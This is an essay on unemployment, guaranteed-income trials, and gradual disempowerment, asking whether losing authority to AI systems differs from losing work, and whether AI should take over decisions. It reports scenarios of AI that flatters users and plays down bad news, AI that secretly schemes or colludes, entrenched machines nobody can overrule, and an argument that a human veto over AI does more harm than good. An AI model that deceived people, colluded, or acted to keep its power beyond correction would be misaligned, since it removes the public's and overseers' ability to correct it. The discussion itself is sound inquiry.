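If unemployment harmed people mainly by taking their income, regular payments should repair most of the harm. The best recent test is an American trial that ran from November 2020 to October 2023. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report that two nonprofits gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month throughout the trial, whether or not they worked. Another 2,000 people, chosen by the same random draw, got $50 a month. The recipients were between 21 and 40, and the money raised their household income by about 40%. At the end, 96% of the participants were still answering surveys, which is very unusual.

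By the researchers' revised estimates, recipients were 3.9 percentage points less likely to have a job and worked one to two hours less a week. Their own earnings and other income fell by about $1,800 a year. They spent most of the freed time on leisure, and the researchers could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare or self-improvement. Recipients also became more interested in starting a business, but the number who started one did not clearly rise.

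Recipients felt better in the first year, but by the second the difference had shrunk and was no longer significant. In *Does Income Affect Health?*, Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found large improvements in stress and access to food that soon faded, and no gain in mental health after the first year.

Smaller trials have been more encouraging. In Stockton, California, 131 people received $500 a month for two years and had lower mental distress than a comparison group of 200, according to *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency*, which appears on the website of an advocacy group that helped fund the trial. A trial among Black women in Georgia, reported in *Improvements in stress and sleep following 24-months of Guaranteed Income* (2026), found less distress and better sleep after one and two years. These results deserve some weight, but small trials often lose many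 participants. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, a review of 122 American pilots from a conservative think tank, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) found that randomised trials lost 37% of their participants on average. The one with the most recipients, in Los Angeles, gave 3,202 people $1,000 a month for a year and lost 55% of its participants.

Across the 30 randomised trials that reported on employment, Corinth and Mayhew found that the share of people with jobs rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points, but in the four largest trials it fell by 3.2 points. They advise caution in applying these results to a permanent national scheme.

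All these trials gave money to people for whom work was still available, and most people in the large one kept their jobs. The trials are good evidence that an extra $1,000 a month does not make people lastingly happier, but much weaker evidence about whether someone with no prospect of a job could live well on a guaranteed income.

### Which goods have other sources

Enough money can replace a wage, but it is less clear whether it also relieves the distress of unemployment. *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment* (2005), a review of 104 studies, found that the amount of unemployment benefits made no difference to the link between unemployment and mental health. Yet in Paul and colleagues' analysis, a person's financial situation was the strongest predictor. Both findings could be true if even the more generous benefits left people short of money. In that case, a much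 larger payment might relieve their distress.

People can have daily structure, activity and company without a wage, and universities give students a fair amount of all three. Paul and colleagues found only a small overall gap between students and employed people (0.18). For homemakers the gap was 0.25 and not statistically significant, but so few studies covered them that the true gap could be much larger. Paul and colleagues suggest that employment partly explains both results, because education prepares people for jobs and many homemakers are on leave from one. They may be right, but a university could keep its timetable even if its graduates never took jobs, though people might be less willing to attend.

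Retired people are a harder test, since few of them will return to work. They reported about as large a shortfall in Jahoda's functions as unemployed people did (0.70 against 0.61), and it was largest for social contact and activity. Yet retirement doesn't seem to do great damage. Filomena and Picchio (2023), in *Retirement and health outcomes in a meta-analytical framework*, linked involuntary retirement to only slightly worse health. Perhaps Jahoda's functions are less essential than she believed, at least for older people, or perhaps choosing to stop helps.

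Retirement is more reassuring about status, since retired people reported only slightly less of it than people with jobs (0.16) and far more than the unemployed. A pensioner and an unemployed man of sixty may spend their days in much the same way, but neighbours regard the pensioner as having earned his rest. Societies created that distinction and might create others. Gedikli and colleagues note that unemployment hurts more where people feel strongly that everyone should work, so the shame might fade if hardly anyone did. Evidence from Marienthal points the other way, because nearly everyone there lost work together and the village was still miserable, though poverty again complicates the comparison. Picchio and Ubaldi's finding that unemployment did more harm to health where more people were unemployed also counts against the idea. But that could be explained by new jobs being harder to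 find in those places.

The sense of contributing seems harder to supply. Even poor jobs provide some of it. In *The need for work*, a study of 998 people in Germany, unskilled manual workers reported more shared purpose, structure and contact than people without jobs. Volunteers can get it too, and Paul and colleagues mention unemployed people who repair toys for children. But this depends on the toys needing repair. If a machine could mend them all overnight, the volunteers might still enjoy the repairs as a hobby, but they would no longer be contributing.

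### Danaher on life without work

In late 2026, the clearest figures on AI taking over work are Anthropic's, and they measure tasks rather than jobs. The share of the company's research that Claude leads grew to about a quarter in six months. Cheaper research can lead a company to do more of it and hire more people, so this growth does not show whether anyone lost a job, at Anthropic or at the companies that buy its models.

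John Danaher, the philosopher who warned about algocracy, thinks a life without work could be better than the one most people have now. In an essay published by IEET, an ethics and technology think tank, he discusses Gheaus and Herzog's paper and explains that by "work" he always means paid work. Bringing up a child or restoring a boat for pleasure does not count, so people could still make great efforts in a world without work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Approaches to Work and Labor* also warns against equating work with employment.

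Danaher's 2019 book, *Automation and Utopia*, argues that paid work is bad for most people and is getting worse. Employers have too much power over their workers, jobs take over people's time even at home, and many workers never know how long their job will last. An individual can't do much about this, since anyone who refuses the terms loses out to someone who accepts them. Danaher therefore thinks people should welcome machines that can do the work, as long as they still have an income. He suggests they could fill their time with games, which the philosopher Bernard Suits defined as voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles. People still play chess although machines play it far better. A good club offers its members company, recognition, a chance to excel and a regular schedule.

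But a chess player does rather little for other people, and *Good Work*, a reply to Gheaus and Herzog, holds that doing things for others matters most. On this view, people mostly want the skill and self-fulfilment that work offers only if they also want part of their lives to be about the good of others. A lifetime of games might then seem empty even to someone who was winning. Danaher could answer that people do a great deal for each other that no machine can, such as visiting a friend in hospital, where the visit matters because of who came. This is a good answer for friends and families, but it fits strangers less well, and much of the satisfaction of being a nurse or a bus driver comes from being useful to strangers.

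*Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"* (Francois, 2019) suggests that people would still have some useful work even if machines were better at producing everything. They would have to decide what the machines should aim at, and keep deciding as their values changed. For example, a goal set in 2035 might take no account of animals, and by 2050 people might care more about them. Somebody would need to find out what the machines were doing, explain it to everyone else, and organise the decision. Francois expects this to take an immense effort, particularly in countries that give all citizens a voice. The work would supply purpose and probably status. But he also expects that no one will fully understand the machines by then, which would make the work much harder to do well.

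### Bargaining power

Neither Jahoda nor Gheaus and Herzog list bargaining power among the goods of work, though Gheaus and Herzog discuss it at some length. They point out that most people depend on their job more than their employer depends on them, especially people who have a family to support or a home to pay for. This lets employers offer lower pay and worse conditions. A basic income should help, since people could afford to quit.

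Suppose a woman packs boxes, and her work is worth £600 a week to a warehouse. With rent due on Friday and nothing saved, she may accept £250. If the state paid her £300 a week whether she worked or not, she could turn down the £250 and hold out for £400, and the warehouse would still gain £200 by hiring her. In the American trial, Vivalt and colleagues found no sign that recipients' wages rose, and could rule out an increase of more than 60 cents an hour. But the payments were due to stop after three years, and an employer would seldom have had more than a few recipients on its staff, so a permanent payment to everyone might do more to raise wages.

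Suppose the warehouse can buy a machine that packs the same boxes for £100 a week. It will not pay her more than that, however much she has in the bank. She can afford to refuse the job, but her refusal would cost the warehouse almost nothing. A union would not help much either, because its power comes mainly from its members' ability to stop work together.

Her £300 now comes entirely from the state, which has to raise the money from somebody. Francois expects extreme inequality between the people who own the machines and those who have only their labour to sell. He argues that once machines do all the inventing, governments could tax the owners or nationalise the machines without slowing growth, because people would no longer need rewards for inventing. But he expects owners to resist, and notes that the Soviet elite ruled for decades after losing its people's cooperation, even without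 advanced robots. Giving every citizen shares in the machines would be safer than an annual payment, since governments usually find it harder to confiscate property than to cut a budget. However, the value of the shares would still depend on the courts' willingness to enforce ownership rights.

People who lose this leverage can still vote, so they may not lose political influence as well. But if the government cut the payment to £250, the woman and everyone else who used to pack boxes could not threaten to strike.

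## Whether losing authority is a different harm from losing work

The woman who used to pack boxes has lost her wage and her power to strike. The farmer has kept his income but no longer uses his own judgement about his fields. If these are two forms of one harm, a government might repair both with one policy, such as a guaranteed job or income. The case for treating them as different harms has four premises:

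1. Two harms are distinct if each can occur without the other and the cure for one leaves the other in place.
2. People can keep their jobs and lose authority over the decisions their society makes.
3. People can lose their jobs and keep that authority.
4. Guaranteeing everyone an income or a job does not restore authority.

The first premise is a test for telling harms apart, and it works well in medicine. Rubella in pregnancy can leave a child both deaf and blind, but deafness and blindness are different harms because many people have only one of them and treating one does not treat the other. The test ignores causes, so two harms can count as different even if the same event usually causes both.

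Asking whether one harm can occur without the other may also be too easy a test of whether they are different. A night guard who works alone has a wage without the company of colleagues, yet both are among the things people lose when they lose a job. Perhaps authority is just one more thing that jobs supply. The best reply is that most people, like those in the town that lost its maternity ward, never got authority from their jobs.

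### Four countries and a reservoir

Four imaginary countries, Aster, Birk, Corran and Dell, are equally rich and have equally good planning software. Each needs to flood a valley to store drinking water.

In Aster most adults have jobs. Its water engineers use the software to compare valleys and can explain why they recommend one. The people who live in that valley hire their own engineer, who shows that the forecast assumes a closed paper mill will reopen. Parliament chooses a smaller valley.

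Birk has as many jobs as Aster, because its law guarantees a job at a decent wage to anyone who wants one. Its engineers enter rainfall readings, answer letters and sign the plan that the software produces. They cannot tell the people in the valley why the software chose that plan. Nobody in the country can draw up a rival plan, so parliament approves the software's.

In Corran, machines do nearly all the paid work, and the state pays every adult a comfortable income. Some people study rivers because they enjoy it, and they are good enough to find mistakes in the software's plans. The government has to put every large project to an assembly of citizens chosen by lot, which can reject it. The assembly sends back the plan for a reservoir twice.

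Dell pays the same income as Corran, but nobody there understands the plans or has the power to stop them. People in the valley get a letter telling them the date by which they must leave.

| | People keep authority | People lose authority |
|---|---|---|
| Most adults have jobs | Aster | Birk |
| Few adults have jobs | Corran | Dell |

Suppose Dell's government wants to make amends. If it guarantees everyone a job, Dell turns into Birk. If it doubles everyone's income, people in the valley will be richer when they leave but will understand no better why they are leaving. To turn Dell into Corran, the government would have to help people learn to make and criticise plans, and then give them the power to reject the government's plans. That would create few jobs, and many people might still miss the routine and status that a job can bring.

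Money does give people some authority. The people in Aster's valley could object partly because they could afford an engineer. But the people in Birk could raise the same sum and still find no engineer to hire.

### Decision poverty and reverse centaurs

The four invented countries show only that one loss could in theory happen without the other. Birk, where everyone works and nobody can question the plan, is fairly easy to recognise in real workplaces. Thakur, a professor of public policy in Bengaluru, described something like it in the Indian newspaper DT Next in 2026 and called it "decision poverty", meaning "the gradual erosion of opportunities to exercise consequential judgement". A financial analyst suffers from it if she used to build investment scenarios and now reviews the ones a machine generates. So does a doctor who sees the machine's diagnosis before forming her own view. Both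 keep their jobs and their pay. Once the machine's recommendation becomes the default, disagreeing is harder for them than agreeing, although they still answer for the result.

Thakur expects decision poverty to come early to places that have built their economies on educated professionals, such as the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. This is plausible, but Thakur doesn't measure it. Thakur cites an International Labour Organization estimate that one worker in four is in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI. The estimate counts jobs that the technology could affect, so it would be just as high if AI gave all those workers more to decide.

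The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow (2025), in *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, describes a harsher version. In automation theory, a centaur is a person assisted by a machine, and a reverse centaur is a person who has to assist a machine. Doctorow's example is a freelance writer whose summer reading guide recommended books that a chatbot had made up. The writer had produced almost all of a 64-page supplement, whereas a journalist who had once worked on similar lists remembered three interns, supervised by an experienced colleague and backed by a fact-checking department. Doctorow concluded that the freelancer's real job was to take the blame for the machine's mistakes.

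Doctorow himself used an AI program to transcribe 30 hours of podcasts to find a quotation, which he then checked against the recording. He was happy with the result, and he thinks the difference is that he chose when and how to use the machine. According to *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace with AI*, Washington Monthly's review of his 2026 book, he expects no mass unemployment. He thinks employers will fire some people and overload the rest with their work, but much of the harm he describes falls on people who still have jobs.

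The freelancer and the financial analyst need different kinds of help. He had an unreliable machine and too much to do, so a longer deadline and a few colleagues would have solved most of his problem. Her machine is usually right, which gives her less and less reason to think. Social Europe's *AI Didn’t Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking* describes an editor who reads AI summaries all day, finds nothing wrong for a month and stops paying attention. It also reports that IKEA kept its 8,500 call-centre workers after a chatbot took over the routine questions. IKEA retrained them to handle the hard cases and to sell interior design by video, which may well need more judgement than their old job. So people who keep their jobs when AI arrives can end up deciding less or more than before.

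Thakur and Doctorow both write about judgement at work, which is narrower than authority over collective decisions. If a paint company turned its chemists into reverse centaurs, their jobs would be worse, but the public would have as much say as before. A union might win back the chemists' control over their tools, but that would not help people who wanted to stop a reservoir. The chemists' loss is closer to a loss of excellence, which Gheaus and Herzog count among the goods of work.

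When a worker makes decisions on the public's behalf, the same change can cause both kinds of loss. The National's *When AI lightens the workload, decisions get heavier* (2026) describes an imaginary caseworker who used to read every request in full and now receives each one with an AI system's recommendation. She can accept it in seconds, but if she overrides it she has to defend a different decision. One applicant missed a deadline because they were in hospital. The system applies the policy correctly and recommends refusal, and she accepts, as she always does. Her job is duller than it was, and the applicant, employed or not, has lost the one person who might have made an exception.

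Neither the caseworker nor Birk is evidence of how often people keep their jobs and lose authority. But the premise is only that this can happen, and the caseworker's example is plausible.

### Whether a state listens to citizens it does not need

Corran, where machines do the work and citizens still decide, is harder to believe in. People have governed without paid jobs. Britain paid its members of parliament no regular salary until 1911, and many of the men who ran the country before then lived on rents. But their land gave everyone else a reason to listen to them, while the people of Corran have little that their government needs.

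Kulveit and colleagues, who set out the theory of gradual disempowerment, expect that a government that raises most of its revenue from AI will have less reason to invest in its citizens. Speaking to CBS News, Kulveit compared countries run mostly by AI to today's oil states, which he said tend to be authoritarian because they do not rely on most of their citizens for taxes. Political scientists call a state that lives on such income, rather than on taxing its citizens, a rentier state.

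*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) describes how oil might hinder democracy. Oil gives the government a large income that does not come from taxpayers. The ruler uses this money to keep taxes low and public spending high, which weakens the demand for democracy, and to buy the loyalty of the armed forces, who silence anyone who still objects.

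Researchers have argued for a quarter of a century about whether this happens. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy* (2001) tested the "rentier effect" as one of three explanations of why oil might be bad for democracy. But comparing countries can mislead, because Saudi Arabia differs from Sweden in much besides oil. Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism* (2008) therefore followed each country over time, and found no sign that depending on oil or minerals undermined democracy. They published a version of this study in 2011 with data going back to 1800.

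Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. They attribute the change to a wave of nationalisations and new contracts in the 1970s, which shifted most of the oil profits in poorer countries from foreign companies to governments.

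This is a good explanation because it fits both the new pattern and the earlier lack of one, and later work also supports it. Andersen, Hamang and Ross studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic than before. That count proves little alone, since countries without oil were also becoming more democratic for much of the period. But after 15 years, the 36 countries had also gained about 9 points on a 100-point democracy index relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, and pro-democracy protests became more common. Even so, these countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

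*The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* uses geology to study the question, because a government can choose how much oil to pump but not how much lies under its territory. It reports that oil holds back democracy, but it found no evidence that oil leads to more coup attempts or armed conflict within countries. This is roughly what we would expect if the worry about Corran is right, since citizens can slowly lose their leverage without noticing any single violent event.

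Researchers still disagree about how oil wealth affects politics. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, thought that researchers were perhaps further from agreement than a decade or more earlier. They mention the view that oil merely stabilises whatever kind of government a country already has. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, also see no consensus, although they think there is substantial evidence that great oil wealth props up authoritarian rule. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll studied Guyana after its huge oil discovery and found that its politics had not changed as resource curse theory predicts.

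Institutions may explain much of the disagreement. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, used a Brazilian law that divides offshore oil royalties among towns by a fixed formula. Local politicians cannot influence the formula, so the money arrives almost at random. Across about 950 municipalities, the royalties helped mayors win re-election mainly where local institutions were weak. Mayors there hired more public employees and spent more on their campaigns. Bhavnani and colleagues expected strong courts, legislatures and auditors to prevent this. They also discuss Norway, which was already rich and well governed when it found oil, and stayed a democracy.

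So Corran might last if it had strong institutions before the machines' income arrived. The comparison with oil may be too hopeful, though, because oil states need soldiers, police officers and clerks, and AI could replace many of them. Strong institutions work partly because clerks can refuse unlawful orders. Norway's government also needs its people's labour and taxes, while Corran's hardly needs either.

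The evidence from the 1970s also complicates proposals to replace wages with a guaranteed income. Oil seems to have harmed democracy only once governments collected the profits themselves. A state that took most of the profits from AI and paid them out to its citizens would replace their lost income, but it might also weaken their authority over the government. Leaving the profits with the companies would avoid this danger, but the government would then depend on a few very rich firms and would probably listen to them.

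If every country like Corran eventually turned into Dell, that would show that losing work leads to losing authority, not that the two are the same harm. People in Corran would lose their jobs, live for a while under decisions they could still reject, and then lose the power to reject them.

### Rule by a few, or by no one

The loss of authority might also reduce to a harm other than unemployment. Tom Davidson, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, grants in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that most people could lose their influence. But he thinks the convincing accounts of how this would happen either depend on misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues something other than what people want from it, or end with a small group of people holding power.

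Davidson reasons that if machines take over all the work, the income will go to the people who own them. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it. In his view, the leaders of a few dominant countries and companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control, and would be few enough to agree on stopping it. He guesses that a future in which AI is aligned and everyone still loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

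If Davidson is right, people in Dell have suffered an old kind of loss, because somebody rules them. That loss would still not be a kind of unemployment, since a dictator can run a country in which everyone has a job. His argument instead challenges the idea that a country could end up like Birk without a group of people using the software to get their way.

In the discussion under Davidson's notes, Kulveit replied that he expects an institution's AI systems to serve the institution rather than the people nominally in charge, who already tend to be more its servants than its masters. His example was His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, which descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. At first the king had a large say in the duties and could spend the money. The authority still collects in the king's name, but he no longer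 has either power. Kulveit argued that if government AI systems served the state in general, no human would hold real power and people would only rubber-stamp decisions. If the systems served a president personally, the country would have become a dictatorship, and he expects that both officials and citizens would resist this.

Davidson asked in return why officials would not see this coming and change the systems' goals, and why AI that served the state would not pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people. The health ministry case suggests an answer to the first question. The software did what the ministry bought it to do, and neither the minister nor the supplier gained the power that the planners and townspeople lost. Nobody saw this loss coming because every step looked sensible. But parliament could still abolish that system, whereas Davidson is thinking of whole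 states, whose leaders would have much stronger reasons to pay attention. His second question is harder to answer, since software that protected people well would leave them with much less to complain about.

Davidson also tried to make the strongest case against his own view. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. The companies sell AI that flatters its users and plays down bad news, because this sells better. People come to believe that what they are doing is reasonable, and a growing share of the world's resources goes to purposes nobody would have chosen. He found the story coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely, partly because employees would want truthful AI for their own work and companies could use truthful models internally even if they sold flattering ones. The disagreement depends largely on whether leaders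 would get honest warnings and act on them together.

One critic disputed Kulveit's royal example, pointing out that British kings lost much of their power by force. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, James II lost his throne, and the American colonies broke away through war. Later kings gave up the rest peacefully, after seeing Louis XVI executed in France. On this reading, the equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover in some countries and surrender in others, which is the familiar kind of AI disaster rather than a gradual one. The critic thought persuasion had also played a part, though a smaller one, because most of the best writers were commoners and the aristocrats who read them sometimes changed their minds.

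The critic is right that force began the kings' decline, but long disuse completed it. No British monarch has refused to sign a bill since 1708, though the power to refuse still exists in law. The minister who signs hospital plans that she has no grounds to reject is in much the same position. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts that whole populations will end up there too, keeping their votes and formal authority while real power moves to processes unaffected by whether anyone takes part.

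The comparison with kings fails in one respect, because in Birk nobody gained what the public lost. The kings' power went to members of parliament and ministers, who wanted it and whom voters could later remove, so the public largely benefited.

### Whether the harm falls on each person or on the public

A public can lose a great deal of influence even though most of its members never had much individually. Suppose ten million people vote for one of two parties, each equally likely to choose either, and one more person then votes. Her vote settles the result only if the ten million tie. For n voters the chance of a tie is about √(2/πn), which is about 1 in 4,000 here, and real elections are seldom this evenly balanced. If the government took away only her vote, she would lose almost no influence over who governs, but if it took away everyone's, the public would lose all of its influence.

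Bales usefully separates three things that powerful AI systems might do to people. Domination means having illegitimate power over them. Incapacitation means undermining their ability to build good lives, for example by depriving them of food, shelter or social connections. Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a species loses influence over the shape of civilisation. In one of his examples, people keep control of most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Nobody on Earth is poor or oppressed, but humanity has no say in most of what happens. Bales admits that some people would not call this disempowerment, and leaves the question open.

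Unemployment is much more like incapacitation. It makes it harder for particular people to live well, and researchers can find those people and ask them how they are. One man can be out of work in a country where everyone else has a job, but he cannot be the only person in Birk without a say, because his say depends on whether anyone can explain the reservoir and whether parliament has another plan to choose. This difference in kind also explains why a guaranteed income does not bring authority back. A government can pay each household separately, but it cannot provide a working public debate that way.

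However, Bales's category is too broad to fit the loss exactly. A dictator is human, so by Bales's definition humanity keeps its influence under a dictatorship, even though millions of citizens have lost theirs. The scale from 0 to 1 that Sienicki and Sienicki imagine for rating human influence has the same problem. They acknowledge that one number doesn't show how influence is distributed among people or which decisions they can still contest. The loss in Birk falls on the public of one country rather than humanity as a whole, and it would be a loss even if some people elsewhere still ran their own affairs.

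People collectively have the capacity to set goals and change them later, and they could lose it. Someone could object that a public never really decides anything, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) accepts much of this. It describes humanity as having no central authority and no explicit goals, with a direction that emerges from billions of people and countless institutions. Even without a central authority, people can change course. In 1800 most adults in Britain could not vote, and over the next century and a quarter they changed this, partly by persuading people who could.

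This also answers the worry about people who never had much say. A docker or factory worker with little influence over the government loses little if her country turns into Birk. But her children lose the way people in her position have gained influence, because the people in charge won't be able to change the plan even if someone persuades them to.

Some of the harm falls on individuals. The applicant who was in hospital and the people in the flooded valley each met a decision that nobody could explain or reconsider. People can also lose their own judgement in private life without any change in how their country runs. *Who's in Charge* (2026) separates this "situational disempowerment", which happens in a person's own use of AI, from the more permanent and structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. *Who's in Charge* does not treat deferring to AI as a problem in itself, but it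 becomes one if, for instance, it leaves people with a distorted view of reality or with value judgements that are not truly their own. A resident of Birk could easily avoid these problems and think for herself, yet still have no effect on the reservoir.

The two harms differ in kind, but each makes the other more likely. People whose work nobody needs have less power to make a government listen, especially where courts and parliaments were already weak. People without authority have no reliable way to protect whatever replaced their wages. If Dell's government halved everyone's income next year, nobody could show that the cut was unnecessary or stop it. People in Corran could find the mistake and vote the cut down, so even someone who cares only about income has a good reason to care about authority.

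In Birk, the case for human authority has to rest on something other than jobs or results. Its people have secure jobs. Suppose also that the software chose the right valley, the water is clean, bills have fallen, and the families who had to move got good houses. The people of Birk had no say in the decision, and if they had, they might well have chosen a worse valley.

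## Whether better decisions would make the loss harmless

If the software gave the people of Birk a better reservoir than they would have chosen, it is hard to say what they should want back.

Much depends on the machine, so suppose Birk could have either of two. The infallible machine always picks the best plan. The entrenched machine picks the best plan more often than people would, but it sometimes makes mistakes, and nobody can switch it off because the waterworks and hospitals would stop the same day. Nobody is likely to build the infallible machine, but imagining it is useful because any remaining complaint about it must concern something other than bad decisions.

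### Rule by whoever knows best

Philosophers argued about wise rulers long before anyone could hope to build one. Plato wanted the people most capable of ruling wisely to rule, and in the nineteenth century John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for the educated. Epistocracy is the general name for rule by whoever is most likely to decide correctly. Danaher sets out the argument for it in four steps:

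1. Some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produces them, and people should judge a procedure's legitimacy by its outcomes.
2. In any society, some people are better than others at knowing which outcomes these are.
3. A procedure is more likely to be legitimate if those people have all or most of the power to decide.
4. So a society's decisions are more likely to be legitimate if it concentrates authority in the people who know best.

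This argument applies to software as well as to people. Danaher points out that whoever knows best need not be a permanent elite, and might know best about only one kind of decision for a short time.

Danaher hesitates over the first step because he thinks legitimacy depends on both outcomes and procedure. If only outcomes mattered, a court could legitimately torture witnesses as long as this made its verdicts more accurate. If only procedure mattered, people would have to accept a process that treated everyone with respect but reliably produced terrible decisions. On his view, the infallible machine has a very strong claim to rule, but a procedure with slightly worse results could still be more legitimate if it treated people much better.

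The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a subtler reason for obeying someone who knows better. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) he held that the normal way to justify authority over a person is to show that she will act better on the reasons she already has by following its directives than by working things out for herself. Suppose that during a drought every household in Birk wants to leave enough water for its neighbours. No household can work out a fair amount alone, because that depends on the level of the reservoir and on what everyone else uses. A ration lets each household do what it already had reason to do. Raz thought people should follow such a ration instead of weighing it against their own estimate, since they would lose the benefit by second-guessing it.

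He made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. A matchmaker might choose a better husband for a woman than she would, and still have no authority over whom she marries. By this test, the infallible machine would have authority over Birk's water, and even over the families in the valley, provided that their own reasons include other people's need to drink. It would have no authority over matters that people have good reason to decide for themselves. Individuals clearly have such matters, but it is less obvious that a whole public does.

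The entrenched machine does worse by Raz's test, because its authority is justified only while following it serves people's reasons better than their own judgment would. If it fell behind human planners on maternity wards, it would lose its legitimate authority over wards, but Birk would still have to close the wards it chose.

Davidson doubts that aligned AI would disempower everyone, but he does not think handing over control would be bad in itself. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he describes people as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and thinks aligned AI could be much better in all three respects. He compares leaving big decisions to humans with leaving them to a ten-year-old, and says refusing to hand over control could be "a grave mistake". He also suggests that handing it over could increase people's effective control, since he cares about whether decisions are good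 for people or are what they would have wanted.

That is a reasonable way to talk about control. A sailor who uses an autopilot may end up closer to her port than if she had steered herself. But she chose the port, and she can turn the autopilot off. If she could not turn it off, she would still reach the port she chose, but she could not change course if she changed her mind.

### The case for morally reflective machines

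*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes a fuller case. Bentham's Bulldog is the pseudonym of Matthew Adelstein, an ethics blogger who was a visiting scholar at Forethought, the research organisation that published the essay. He wants to hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that change their values in response to good moral arguments.

He gives three reasons to expect such systems to decide better than people. Evolution had no moral aim when it produced humans, but engineers can train a machine to be compassionate and honest, with no obvious upper limit. He also expects AI to be more intelligent than people, and quick enough to cope when technology changes faster than any person can think.

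The case for AI systems that reflect on moral questions is that every past society made terrible moral mistakes, and it would be surprising if ours were the first that did not. Most people, for example, have never considered whether the suffering of wild animals matters. If AI systems only preserved the values of the early twenty-first century, they would preserve its mistakes too.

Hard moral questions can also have enormous consequences. Suppose a planner must choose between founding a settlement of 100 people with 10 units of wellbeing each and one of 2,000 people with 1 unit each. Totalism, which ranks outcomes by total wellbeing, favours the large settlement by 2,000 to 1,000. Critical-level theories count an extra life as good only if its wellbeing is above a certain level. If that level is 2, the small settlement scores 100 × (10 − 2) = 800 and the large one scores 2,000 × (1 − 2)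 = −2,000. Philosophers who have spent their careers on this question disagree about it. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that the public would ever settle the question, or would act on the answer if an AI system told them.

He guesses that a compromise between reasonable moral theories would achieve less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future, and that a future nobody guides would achieve less than a tenth of that, or under 1% of the best. The case for taking the risk depends heavily on these guesses. It would be far weaker if people left in charge achieved half of what is possible.

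He would not hand over authority yet. He thinks people should first have strong evidence that the systems are not secretly scheming. The systems should also be good at philosophy, willing to revise their values, consistent in their preferences and intelligent enough for the decisions involved. They should have already done well with smaller responsibilities, such as running a company.

He answers the objection that people would lose their say by arguing that they already hand power to elected representatives, and that few object to denying children the vote. But voters can remove their representatives, and children grow up and get the vote. His stronger argument is that most minds in the future will probably be digital, and that if they are conscious, keeping power in human hands would disenfranchise almost everyone. This is a serious argument about who belongs to the public, but it would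 apply even if digital minds were no wiser than people, so it does not show that better decisions make up for losing a say.

He also suggests that people could keep control of the solar system while AI made decisions about the rest of the universe. Residents of Birk who cared mainly about their own valleys might think this a fair arrangement.

He thinks a human veto would make things worse, just as letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would. Suppose a machine makes 100 decisions and gets 5 wrong. People with a veto stop half of the wrong decisions, but they also block a tenth of the right ones. They prevent 2.5 mistakes and lose 9.5 good decisions, so the veto does harm if every decision matters equally. It helps if the average mistake is more than 3.8 times as harmful as blocking a good decision, which is plausible for decisions that nobody can undo, such as flooding a valley.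 The chess comparison is also limited because people may not agree on what makes a decision good, as chess players agree on what counts as winning.

He has a good answer to nearly every objection to the infallible machine. If having a say is valuable, a machine that is always right will take that value into account and leave people the right amount of say. People in Birk would then decide whatever it is best for them to decide, but they would do so with the machine's permission.

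A machine that nobody can overrule is harder to defend, even if it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose that in 100 decisions people make 20 mistakes and the machine makes 5. If people take an average of four years to correct a mistake, they live with 80 years of mistakes in total. If the machine's mistakes last 30 years, because they come from a blind spot and people can't correct them, the total is 150. The machine does better only if its mistakes last less than 16 years on average. A reflective system would find and correct many of its own mistakes, which is a good reason to prefer one, but it might miss mistakes in the way it reflects.

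Bentham's Bulldog accepts some of this. If handover happens early, he wants a legal process that would let people take power back. On Forethought's podcast, he and the host discussed whether handover should be reversible or whether we should "tie ourselves to the mast" so that we cannot undo it. In his essay, he also asks why it is riskier for AI to hold power that might return to people than for people to hold power that might pass to AI. One answer is that people who wait can usually hand over power later, but may be unable to take it back afterwards. He notes that waiting has drawbacks too, because people have kept harmful institutions going for centuries.

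*Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) suggests a way to avoid the choice. Developers would stop aiming AI at either a final idea of the good or unconditional obedience to someone. AI would instead preserve the agents and institutions that moral thinking needs to develop, and guarantee a minimum level of welfare. The proposal is openly speculative. It aims at the moral progress that Bentham's Bulldog hopes for, but it treats the people and institutions that argue about morality as something to protect, not outgrow.

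One reader who commented on the essay at Forethought's site argued that there was a more immediate danger: whoever could rewrite the machines' values would capture every institution at once. Bentham's Bulldog replied that machines controlled by a government or company would not be the virtuous ones he wants to hand over to. The reader answered that an owner could make them virtuous to win people's trust, then take control. As a safeguard, the essay suggests letting AI act only where systems from several rival companies agree, with investigators checking for collusion. That would make capture harder, though it would depend on the companies staying rivals.

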